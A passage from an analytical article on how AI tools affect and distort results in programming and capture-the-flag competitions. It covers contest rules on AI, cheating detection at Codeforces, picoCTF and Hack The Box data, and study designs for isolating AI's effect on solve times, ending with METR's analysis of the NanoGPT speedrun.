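The official explanation for the end of Advent of Code's global leaderboard doesn't blame AI, although many accounts do. Wastl writes that the leaderboard had become one of the largest sources of stress for him, for the site's servers and for many users. Some people attacked the site by flooding it with traffic, and many users wrongly concluded from their times that they were worse programmers than others. AI comes up only in separate answers, where Wastl advises against using it and compares it to sending a friend to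 the gym for you. He complains of people going "way outside the spirit of the contest", which could include AI use, but his only example is the attacks. The leaderboard's removal is therefore not evidence that AI had corrupted the times. The unusually fast times of 2024 are better evidence, though easier puzzles could also explain them.

### Rules for unsupervised contests

On 14 September 2024, Codeforces restricted the use of AI tools during contests (MikeMirzayanov, 2024, *Rule Restricting the Use of AI*). Contestants may not give an AI system any part of a problem to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it to fix a program that the judge has rejected. They may use AI to translate the problem, write simple code for reading input, and complete syntax. Practice outside contests is exempt. The Decoder connects the rule with OpenAI's release of o1, which had done well in simulated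 Codeforces contests.

Codeforces looks for violations the same way it did before AI. If two contestants submit matching code that wasn't public before the round, it treats this as evidence of cheating. This works when one person copies from another, but two people who ask the same model may get programs that look quite different. When a user raised this problem, MikeMirzayanov replied that Codeforces can't strictly enforce all its rules online. It has also never been able to tell whether a contestant was working alone or with a large team.

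The Japanese site AtCoder started with a narrower ban. Its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* restricted AI only in beginner contests, because problems in the two harder series were supposed to need more flexible thinking. The site later added the middle series, and *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the ban to the hardest. Contestants may now use AI only to translate problems with a prescribed prompt. The rules also ban code completion, which can suggest a sophisticated solution that the contestant never asked for. AtCoder threatens to block groups of offenders from contests and to take legal action, but says that competitive programming has always relied on its participants' integrity.

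The order in which AtCoder extended its ban roughly shows when its organisers began to worry about AI at each level of difficulty. AtCoder is also revising its rules for short contests that call for approximate solutions, where it had allowed AI but banned automated loops that keep improving a program. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* attributes the change to recent systems' ability to do a wide range of the work at a high level.

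### What removals measure

Pan and colleagues calculated the share of contestants Codeforces removed from the standings of 336 rated contests after invalidating their submissions. It was 2–3% in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1, which has the strongest contestants. The share didn't jump after the September 2024 rule, and fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3.

Codeforces users' own counts of cheaters are higher near the top of the standings. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported moving from 3,141st place to 3,017th after Codeforces removed cheaters from its Good Bye 2025 round, so 124 of the 3,140 accounts ahead, or 3.9%, had been removed (ink65536 divided by 3,000 and got 4.13%). ink65536 attributes all of these removals to AI, but a removal doesn't show how an account cheated. In September 2024, megahertz13 (2024) put the share of cheaters in the top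 2,000 of recent contests at more than 4%. Both figures are informal, but if they are about right, the share that Codeforces caught near the top barely changed in 15 months, while AI models became far better at programming.

The number of people caught is a minimum for the number who broke the rules, because organisers miss many cheats and seldom punish innocent people. On another platform, whose internal reports Pan and colleagues saw, thousands of sanctions led to only a handful of successful appeals. A volunteer who looks for cheats on Codeforces had seen users rely on AI across thirty contests without ever being flagged automatically. An official who had caught two hundred AI users in one evening said they came back the next week with new accounts.

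Volunteers also planted deliberately fragile solutions in Telegram groups that trade answers during contests. Hundreds of submissions then failed at the same time on the same obscure case, even though AI had rewritten the code to look different. Code matching would have missed most of these submissions.

The number of removals is not strictly a lower bound on AI use, because it includes removals for ordinary copying. Volunteers flagged one contestant in the study for AI cheating, which the contestant had previously condemned. The contestant admitted to borrowing ideas from classmates in a school computer lab but denied using AI, and opened a new account instead of appealing. If the denial is true, the volunteers mistook ordinary copying for AI use. The case also shows that the number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes, because some contestants don't appeal.

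The share of contestants removed for using AI can stay the same even when AI use rises sharply. If 10% of contestants use AI and organisers catch 40% of them, organisers remove 4% of the field. If use doubles to 20% but contestants get better at hiding it, so that organisers catch only 20% of those users, they still remove 4%.

Pan and colleagues looked for such an increase in contestants' behaviour. After September 2024, more of the accepted programs were in Python, and many more contestants solved problems at nearly regular intervals, as they might if they were pasting one problem after another into a chatbot. Both changes are consistent with wider AI use, but the second measure is weak. It covers contestants with as few as three accepted programs, who have only two intervals to compare. Two intervals count as nearly regular if the longer is less than about one and a half times the shorter.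 If contestants were equally likely to finish a problem in any minute, this would happen by chance up to a fifth of the time. Another weakness is that the study reports the number of such contestants, which also rises when more people enter or more of them solve three problems.

### A sudden change at picoCTF

Kearns and colleagues had more varied data. They work at CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the picoCTF competition for learners, and they analysed the competition's records from 2021 to 2026. In 2026, 14,286 people in 2,978 teams took part. The table covers the best teams, but its solve rate excludes the top five.

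| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Top teams finished within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. Nearly half of active first-time competitors solved at least one hard challenge, up from 20–26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

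The records don't show which tools people used, so Kearns and colleagues tried to rule out three other causes of the speed-up in 2026. They argue convincingly that leaked answers usually produce late bursts of solves among weaker teams, whereas the speed-up began as soon as the competition opened. They also say the challenges were as hard as before and involved kinds of weakness that had once taken days to exploit. But that is the organisers' own judgement, and they don't support it with repeated challenges or a fixed reference competitor.

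The paper is mistaken to rule out an influx of stronger competitors as an explanation. It argues that such an influx would have raised everyone's results equally, whereas newcomers did better while returning competitors' progress slowed. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of returning competitors improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41% after 2023. But a percentile is relative, so strong newcomers would lower the ranks of returning competitors, even those who had improved. The results of American school teams are better evidence of AI use. Half of them solved a hard challenge in 2026, up from about a fifth a year earlier, and the ability of school students is unlikely to change that much in a year.

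Direct evidence also shows that some competitors used AI agents. The logs contain automated scans, as well as wrong answers submitted faster than a person could enter them. Several competitors told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. This evidence doesn't show how many people used agents successfully, but together with how suddenly the results changed, it makes AI the most likely main cause of the change.

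*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who competed for a top-ten international team until the end of 2025, describes how such a change could happen so quickly. GPT-4 could solve many medium challenges from a single prompt, but teams still had to solve most of the hard ones themselves. Once Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands, were available, a team could write a program that started one AI agent for each challenge, leave the agents for an hour, and work only on whatever was left. According to the author, results now depend partly on how many agents a team can afford, and competitors ignore AI bans because organisers of open online contests can hardly enforce them.

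The essay is one player's opinion and gives no counts, but its timing fits the picoCTF results. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, between the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The player also reports that many strong teams have stopped playing or send fewer people. This would make the fastest times slower, so it could hide part of AI's effect.

### How AI-assisted solves distort the human baseline

A few AI users can lower a human baseline made from the fastest times. Suppose the five fastest people on a Project Euler problem take 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 minutes without AI. Their geometric mean is 112 minutes. Three other members give the problem to an AI agent and submit the answer after 10, 15 and 20 minutes. The five fastest times are now 10, 15, 20, 60 and 90 minutes, and their geometric mean is 28 minutes, about a quarter of the original.

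Undisclosed AI use shortens recorded human times only on problems that AI can solve. Times on the other problems stay long, so human time looks like a better predictor of AI success than it is.

Suppose a researcher estimates a model's time horizon by testing it on thirty problems. Without AI, ten take people one hour, ten take four hours and ten take sixteen hours. The model solves nine of the one-hour problems, five of the four-hour problems and one of the sixteen-hour problems. Some competitors use a similar model that solves the same fifteen problems, which cuts the recorded human times for those problems to a quarter.

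| Recorded human time | Solved by the model, using unaided human times | Solved by the model, using recorded times |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no problems | 9 of 9 |
| 1 hour | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 hours | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 |

The model's 50% horizon falls from four hours with unaided times to two hours with the recorded times, even though the model solved the same problems in both cases. It falls to two hours because the success rates under the recorded times are symmetrical around that point. The recorded times also make the fitted curve steeper, raising *β* from about 1.6 to 2.6.

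The ten problems each took people four hours without AI, so human time couldn't predict which five the model would solve. In the recorded data, those five are listed at one hour and the other five at four, so human time separates the two groups perfectly. Part of the drop in AI success as human time increases then comes from competitors' use of AI.

Holmes and Schmitt acknowledge that some of their fastest times may come from people working with AI, especially on recent problems. If the effect were as large as in this example, GPT-5.4's true horizon would be about 8.6 hours rather than 4.28. Nobody knows how large the effect was, and the range of possible errors is wide because the example requires only three AI users per problem and the site has many thousands of members.

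Undisclosed AI use could make the measured growth rate either too low or too high. On Project Euler, horizons doubled about every 62 days from the first record-setting model to the last. If AI-assisted times halved the last model's horizon and left the first model's unchanged, the true doubling time is about 53 days. But competitors may have used AI much stronger than the first model, which would have shortened the times for problems that the first model failed as well as those it solved. The first model's horizon would then have shrunk by the full factor of four and, with the last model's still halved, the true doubling time would be about 76 days.

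AI-assisted times also weaken the test of whether machines scale worse than people. If the five fastest times on every problem came from AI, the test would compare one AI system's effort with another's. The exponent *b* would then tend to be near 1, regardless of how people's solve times grew with difficulty.

Researchers can't correct for undisclosed AI use by deleting suspiciously fast times. Across the 50 problems, the fastest recorded time averages about 16 minutes. Some of those times may come from AI, but excellent mathematicians with good programming libraries can also be that fast on an easy problem. Deleting every time under 15 minutes would remove legitimate human times too, and make the human baseline too slow.

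### Adoption and capability

For the indirect inference, AI-assisted solves are what a researcher hopes to detect. The results do contain information about AI, but they depend on how many competitors use it as well as on what it can do. If a share *a* of the field uses AI, and AI users solve a fraction *c* of the hard challenges while everyone else solves a fraction *u*, then

```
field's solve rate = (1 − a)·u + a·c = u + a·(c − u)
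```

The solve rate alone can't separate what share of people use AI from how much it helps them, because it depends on the product of the two. Suppose people without AI solve 5% of the hard challenges in both years.

| What changed | Share using AI | Solve rate of AI users | Solve rate of the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adoption | 2% → 30% | 50% → 50% | 5.9% → 18.5% |
| Only capability | 30% → 30% | 8% → 50% | 5.9% → 18.5% |
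| Both | 10% → 30% | 14% → 50% | 5.9% → 18.5% |

These solve rates are close to the real ones at picoCTF, which rose from 5–7% to above 18%. In the first row, the AI tools do not improve between the two years. A popular video tutorial or a free subscription for students could produce the whole increase, but someone using the results to measure AI progress would think the technology had improved sharply.

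First-solve times depend on adoption in a different way, because one AI user can be enough to set them. In a field of 3,000 teams, if each has a 0.1% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is

```
1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%
```

Once a few teams have adopted AI, the first-solve time depends more on how good the tools are than on how many more teams adopt them. The median for the whole field hardly changes until a large share of competitors use the tools. If a new tool spreads slowly, first-solve times should therefore fall well before the results of ordinary competitors improve.

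At picoCTF, both changed suddenly in 2026, although at least a few teams had probably tried AI in the previous two years. If the organisers are right that the challenges were no easier, this suggests that the tools available to competitors had become much more useful for hard challenges and that many people adopted them quickly.

A flat series can also hide progress. Suppose AI users' solve rate doubles from 25% to 50%, but a stricter ban cuts their share of the field from 20% to 9%. Under the formula, the field's solve rate stays at about 9%. Harder challenges or the departure of strong teams would have a similar effect.

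Competitors may also lack the best AI systems. Kearns and colleagues cite a Hack The Box event in April 2025 in which five of eight AI-agent teams solved 19 of 20 challenges. First-solve times in picoCTF showed no improvement from 2024 to 2025, even though capable agents existed at around that time.

AI may also improve without yet being able to finish a challenge. A system that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack earns no flag, just like one that fails at the first step. picoCTF's median first-solve time, already five minutes, also can't fall much further, because someone still has to open the challenge, start the agent and submit the answer.

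To separate the effect of wider AI use from that of better AI, researchers need to know which competitors used which tools, and competitors have good reason not to disclose this. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 89% of the 207 contestants agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating, so few would admit to it. Indirect measures such as Yao's practice signature can also be unreliable, because contestants may change their habits for reasons unrelated to AI.

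## Comparisons that isolate the effect of AI

Contestants are unlikely to say how they solved a problem, so researchers have to compare periods or groups that differ in their access to AI. Each comparison relies on an assumption about what would have happened without AI. The weakest design uses only one contest's past results, while the strongest randomly assigns which contestants can use AI.

### A break in the trend

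A segmented regression fits one line to solve times before a date *t₀*, such as the release of a chatbot, and another line after it:

```
log T = α + βt + γD + δ(t − t0)D + controls + noise
```

*T* is the solve time, *t* is the date in years, and *D* is 0 before *t₀* and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *β* is the trend before *t₀*, *γ* is the sudden change at *t₀*, and *δ* is the change in slope after *t₀*. The controls are the number of active competitors and some measure of each problem's difficulty.

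With invented values of −0.10 for *β*, −0.22 for *γ* and −0.15 for *δ*, solve times fall by about 10% a year before the chatbot's release, drop by 20% when it comes out, and then fall by 22% a year. Two years after the release, they are 41% below the old trend. That 41% is AI's effect only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed around the same date. First-solve times on Hack The Box don't meet the second condition, because a new league began three months after ChatGPT's release.

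AI tools also spread gradually, which makes both coefficients hard to interpret. Suppose a tool's effect on log times grows steadily for three years after its release, until times are 40% below the old trend, and then stops growing. A segmented regression on the six years of results after the release would estimate a sudden 12% drop at the release and an extra fall of about 8% a year afterward, even though there was no sudden drop and the extra fall ended after three years.

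Choosing *t₀* is difficult too. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) divides AI's effect on hacking contests into five overlapping phases. Players widely report a jump in performance around January and February 2026. The paper links this jump to growth in the amount of text a model can take in at once, which it says matches the jump better than any single release does. *The CTF scene is dead* instead credits Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. In a monthly series, the dates these explanations imply for *t₀* are only a few data points apart, so a regression could not show which is right.

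A researcher who tries many release dates and keeps the one with the strongest result will probably find a break by chance. With twenty independent dates and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Neighbouring dates aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

Controls can also remove part of AI's effect. Macaulay and colleagues write that AI has opened CTFs to newcomers who would once have given up. If AI brings in more competitors and the fastest time falls because there are more of them, a regression that controls for participation leaves that part of the fall out of its estimate of AI's effect.

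### Open and proctored contests

A contest in which nobody can use AI gives a better idea of what would have happened without it. The difference-in-differences method takes the change in an open contest and subtracts the change in a proctored one. These median solve times are invented:

| Contest | Before AI tools | After AI tools | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.60 |
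| Proctored | 90 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.90 |

Subtracting the logarithms is the same as dividing the ratios, and 0.60 divided by 0.90 is 0.67. The estimated effect of AI is therefore a 33% cut in the open contest's times. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both medians would have changed by the same percentage. The two contests can still differ in how hard their problems are and how strong their entrants are.

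A change in who enters can break this assumption. Suppose strong players quit the open contest because AI users dominate it, and their departure alone raises its median by 10%. AI's true effect is then a cut of 39%, which is larger than the method's estimate. A change in the problems can also break the assumption. Setters of open contests have a reason to choose problems that are hard for AI, while setters of proctored contests don't, so difficulty may change in only one of the two.

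The subtraction also removes gains from training with AI, because those gains also lower times in proctored contests. If that training cut times by 6% in both contests, AI's total effect on the open contest would be a 37% cut, but the method's estimate would be 33%.

Codeforces ratings can't serve as the open series, because they are relative. Researchers need solve times or the share of problems solved.

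Researchers can partly test the assumption that the two series would have moved in parallel without AI by checking whether they did so before AI tools existed. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* applied this check to the practice habits of Codeforces users who had started at different times. Those who started between 2019 and mid-2021 were already following a different trend from earlier users before ChatGPT's release, so Yao doesn't treat the later differences as an effect of AI. A check against the International Olympiad in Informatics would have a gap because its finals moved online in 2020 and 2021.

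Following people who enter both contests in both periods would control for changes in who enters. But people who prepare for proctored finals may be less likely than others to use AI in open rounds, so the result might not apply to all entrants.

### AI teams and human teams on the same problems

Organisers can keep difficulty the same for AI teams and human teams by entering both in the same contest. In Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so the contest compared people using AI with people who were supposed to work without it.

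Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* puts the AI teams' solve rate at 3.2 times the human teams'. The company divided the AI teams' rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives heavy weight to challenges that few human teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, although the AI teams solve only 2.4 times as many challenges per team.

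Other numbers in the report allow a rough check. Only 87 AI teams and 441 human teams solved anything. The report gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7, apparently counting only the teams that solved something. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. On a log scale, more than half of the headline figure therefore comes from the averaging method and from the fact that a larger share of human teams than AI teams solved nothing.

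The ratio also shrinks among stronger teams, to 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared about six AI teams with about 48 human ones. The best of the 958 human teams solved all 36 challenges, and the best of the 120 AI teams solved 32. The participation effect favours the humans here because they had about eight times as many teams, so the eighth-best human team would be a fairer match for the best AI team.

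AI teams in the top 5% were 4.1 times as fast by median solve time, while Hack The Box says in a press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower. These medians cover only teams that solved the challenge. If AI lets a weak team solve a challenge it would otherwise have failed, that team's slow time raises the AI group's median, while a weak human team that fails is left out of the human median. Lower-ranked AI teams could therefore look slower even if AI helped them.

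The main weakness is that teams chose their own group. Teams with a working agent may have been more skilled or more committed. AI teams weren't much more likely to take part, since 77% of those registered attempted something, compared with 72% of registered human teams. Some human-only teams may have used AI, which would narrow the gap, and the report doesn't describe any checks for this. Hack The Box also has a possible conflict of interest, because it sells AI training and its report urges security chiefs to teach their staff to direct AI agents.

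In an earlier contest with 20 challenges, the AI agents worked without human help. Palisade Research and Hack The Box organised it, and it ran from 14 to 16 March 2025, though some accounts, including that of Kearns and colleagues, date it to April, when Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) appeared. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the event for Palisade. The best AI team solved 19 challenges and came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge.

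The challenges suited AI agents. They covered only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and an agent could solve them without connecting to another machine. Palisade had tried to set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half of them.

Anthropic reports that its Claude model solved 19 challenges and came 30th of 161 teams and fourth of eight AI teams. Teams with equal scores were ranked by speed, and the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that without the delay, Claude would have come 22nd and been the top AI team. This conflicts with Petrov and Volkov's standings, in which two other AI teams came 20th and 21st. The two accounts also differ on how many AI teams took part, but in both, several agents solved all but one challenge.

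Claude's placing varied greatly between contests. In April 2025 it solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for the DEF CON contest, both much harder events. At a contest run by Airbnb in June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it fourth. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th, so it would have ranked very differently in a one-hour contest.

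Final placings can also reflect decisions unrelated to ability. CAI, the best AI team in the March contest, finished 859th of 8,129 teams in a broader Hack The Box event a week later. The team had been 22nd after three hours, when it switched its agents off, according to its own paper, *CAI* (2025). One of Palisade's agents solved only five of the event's 62 challenges, because about two thirds of them required connecting to outside machines and Palisade had not built the agent to do so.

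### Replaying old problems

A single contest compares AI with people at one date. To measure AI progress, researchers can run models from successive dates on the same archive of problems, with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. Because the problems are fixed and no humans take part, changes in problem difficulty, human skill and participation can't affect the trend. This reverses the frozen-model check, which keeps the model fixed and changes the problems.

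The main danger is that newer models have been trained on more of the answers. In a hypothetical archive of 100 equally hard problems, half were published between the training cutoffs of an older and a newer model, and half were published after both cutoffs.

| Problems | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that only the newer model could have seen | 15 solved | 35 solved |
| 50 that neither could have seen | 15 solved | 25 solved |
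| All 100 | 30 solved | 60 solved |

The gain is 30 percentage points on the full archive but only 20 on the unseen problems, so a third of the apparent progress comes from leaked answers.

Old and new problems are rarely equally hard, so this check requires matching them by difficulty. Researchers can also cut off internet access and change the numbers in a problem so that a remembered answer is wrong. Reading the model's logs helps too. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a contest in which analysts excluded correct flags that lacked supporting intermediate steps and checked that teams hadn't copied flags from online write-ups.

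Evaluators need to be as careful with the program around the model as with the archive. Petrov and Volkov cite a set of hacking problems of which GPT-4o at first solved up to 40%. After five weeks of work on the program around it, the same model solved 92%. Testing every model with the same program keeps such gains out of the trend, but that program may suit some models better than others.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, varied both the agent program and the model, running four programs with three Claude models on 17 new challenges written for a 24-hour university contest. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. With weaker models, all four programs scored similarly low, so a better program could not make up for a weak model.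 The second place slightly overstates the agents' ability, because luck helps the best of twelve combinations just as it helps the fastest of many people.

A replay can show when AI could have begun to affect contestants' results, but not how much they used it. If no model from 2023 makes progress on that year's hardest problems, AI is unlikely to have caused a fall in human times on them, although it might still have helped contestants with parts of a solution.

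### Assigning AI at random

The cleanest way to measure how much AI helps contestants is to randomly assign who gets it. Any differences between the two groups in skill, motivation or other traits are then due to chance, and both groups face the same problems on the same day.

In at least one contest, the "Man vs. Machine" hackathon in San Francisco in September 2025, the organisers randomly split 37 teams into those that could use AI tools and those that couldn't. The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reports that three teams from each side reached the finals. A team with AI won, and one without came second. METR helped to organise the event. According to the event page, *Man vs. Machine*, another sponsor was Factory, whose coding tool was among those offered to the AI teams.

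The even split of finalists is very weak evidence of whether AI helped. It would occur about 34% of the time if AI made no difference, and about 26% of the time if AI doubled a team's odds of reaching the finals. The teams also built different projects for judges to compare, so the event produced no solve times.

A timed contest with 37 teams would have been too small as well. If log solve times have a standard deviation of 1 and all the teams attempt the same problem, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only a cut in solve time of about 60% or more. Detecting a 30% cut would take around 120 contestants in each group. Many online contests have thousands of entrants, which is enough, but the obstacle there is enforcing a ban on AI.

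Organisers could use fewer people by assigning AI separately for each problem, so that every contestant solves some problems with AI and some without. Comparing each contestant's results with and without AI removes the effect of differences in skill between contestants. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 16 software developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval 2–39%). In a contest with a fixed time limit, though, contestants can spend the time AI saves them on the problems without AI, which can improve those results too.

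METR's attempt to repeat that experiment shows how random assignment can fail. From August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

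Participants in a contest can't withhold tasks, because the organisers choose the problems. But people who depend on AI may still stay away, or give up if they are assigned to the group without it. To account for those who give up, researchers should analyse everyone in their assigned group. They can treat an unsolved problem as slower than any recorded time and compare the groups' median times.

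Alternatively, the organisers can give everyone AI but vary which model they get. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. The pilot can measure how much the newer model adds, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

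A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), randomly assigns 6,806 employees of an Indian technology firm to no AI, a weaker set of AI tools or a stronger one. Participants have three and a half hours for each of two blocks of seven programming tasks, and hidden tests check their code. The models also attempt every task alone. The tasks add features to an application whose source code has never been online, so the models can't have memorised it.

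The August 2026 registration gives no results. The researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, so the trial may understate AI's benefit on ordinary work. They also assigned employees without coding skills only to the AI groups and assume that these employees would have scored zero without AI, which could overstate the benefit.

### Asking contestants

Organisers of any contest can ask participants about their AI use with little effort. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of AI at hackathons, asked participants what they had decided not to use AI for and whether they had credited it in their final submission. People have little reason to hide their AI use where it is allowed. Macaulay and colleagues report that at the 2026 DiceCTF contest, teams openly credited their agents when they were first to solve a challenge.

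In contests that ban AI, organisers could protect honest answers with a coin. Each contestant tosses it in private, says "yes" on heads, and tells the truth on tails. Nobody can tell what a single "yes" means, but the total reveals the share *a* who used AI:

```
share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5a
```

If 600 of 1,000 contestants say yes, about 20% used AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 14–26%. Repeating the question every year would show whether a change in results coincided with wider use of AI.

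Contestants are better at reporting which tools they used than how much the tools helped. METR found that developers' estimates of their speed-up were quite unreliable. Its May 2026 survey has separate questions about speed and value because METR (2026) expects the two to differ. Only speed is relevant to solve times. In Tang and colleagues' contest, participants complained of the AI's flawed reasoning and invented details. Judging by the logs, poor prompts were often the bigger problem. The agents working alone outscored most of the human teams.

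The table lists the designs from weakest to strongest, with self-reports last because they supplement the others.

| Design | Main assumption | Causes removed | Causes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented regression | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the break | Steady improvement; participation and difficulty, as far as the controls measure them | Other events near the break; gradual adoption |
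| Difference-in-differences | Open and proctored results would have moved in parallel | Any change that affects both contests equally | Changes in entrants or problems in one contest; the effect of AI training, which the subtraction hides |
| Separate AI and human entries | The two groups are equally skilled and committed | Problem difficulty; date and time limit | Teams' choice of group; hidden AI use by human teams; different group sizes |
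| Replay on an archive | Models haven't seen the answers, and the tools suit all of them | Human skill; participation; difficulty drift | Leaked answers; differences in tools; how people use AI in practice |
| Random assignment | Contestants follow their assignment and don't drop out selectively | Skill; difficulty; participation; choice of group | Chance differences in small groups; refusal to take part |
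| Self-reported AI use | Contestants answer honestly | None alone, but it measures adoption for the other designs | Every other cause of a change in results |

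## Shared records in which each contribution is logged

Some public challenges log who or what produced each improvement, so researchers don't have to ask the entrants. Each entrant improves the best published solution, and the next entrant starts from the result, whereas entrants in a contest work separately on a new problem. If the log names the AI systems that contributed, researchers can count AI's share of the improvements directly.

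### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants start from a design with 124 million parameters, and the clock stops when the model's loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Everyone uses the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, so faster times must come from a better model design, a better training algorithm or more efficient code. Each record comes with the changed code and a description.

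In April 2026, METR analysed the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher graded how non-obvious each idea was, from "shallow" to "breakthrough", and whether the contributor had imported it from existing work, adapted it or invented it. The researcher graded upgrading a software library as shallow and Muon, a training algorithm invented for the speedrun, as a breakthrough because developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

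Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply to about 32, close to the full speed-up. On a log scale, imported ideas accounted for about 55% of the progress and invented ones for about 14%. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a 21-fold speed-up, or nearly 90% of the progress.

Four of the 77 records in the log, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited to an AI agent alongside a human. A different team built each agent specifically for research or optimisation. Three of the agents mainly made the code more efficient. The fourth, Station, adjusted the training schedule and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

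METR rated none of the four contributions as deep or as invented. It doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, and the small sample supports this caution. A third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so four picked at random from that period would include no inventions about 20% of the time.

AI's share of the progress depends on the start date. Between January 2025 and April 2026, about 63 records cut the training time by 57%. If the four records credited to AI were of average size, they account for about 6% of that progress on a log scale, but only about 1.5% of the progress since May 2024, because most of the speed-up came before agents had contributed anything.

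The log also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely their human co-authors directed them, all of which a fair comparison requires. A model may have seen an idea in its training data. Methods that speed up a tiny model may not work on one a thousand times larger, and training a model from scratch is only one part of AI research.

Even these logs can miss AI use, because an idea from a chatbot is recorded as the contributor's own unless they disclose its source. The count of four could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high if the human co-authors did most of the work.

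### Why progress slowed and then resumed

Training times in the speedrun fell steeply until the end of 2024. METR found little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September. This pattern has several possible explanations, only one of which is that people ran out of ideas and AI then restarted progress.

Early contributors mostly applied published research to the speedrun. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. The supply of useful papers that nobody had yet applied was limited, so progress was likely to slow even if contributors remained as capable as before. This also makes the early human record a poor baseline for AI agents, because people in 2024 could choose from years of unused research, an advantage that agents in 2026 lacked.

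The slowdown also coincided with the departure of the project's organiser, who had developed Muon with colleagues and who joined OpenAI when the record was around three minutes. The organiser stopped contributing and, for some time, didn't review other people's submissions either. Improvements become official records only after review, so the project may have looked more stagnant than it was.

Progress resumed when the project became active again. METR thinks unattributed AI use could conceivably have contributed too. The log can't separate these causes, because it doesn't show how many people were working on the speedrun or for how long.

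The NanoGPT speedrun shows little sign of nearing a limit. Its average improvement has stayed about the same size since January 2025, whereas successive records in video-game speedruns tend to improve by smaller and smaller percentages.

### What an improvement costs

Counting records doesn't show how much an agent achieves compared with a person who puts in the same effort. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The definition assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people.

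To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Six of their records had taken about 142 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8%. Much of the 142 hours went into ideas that failed. METR combined the interviews with an AI model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

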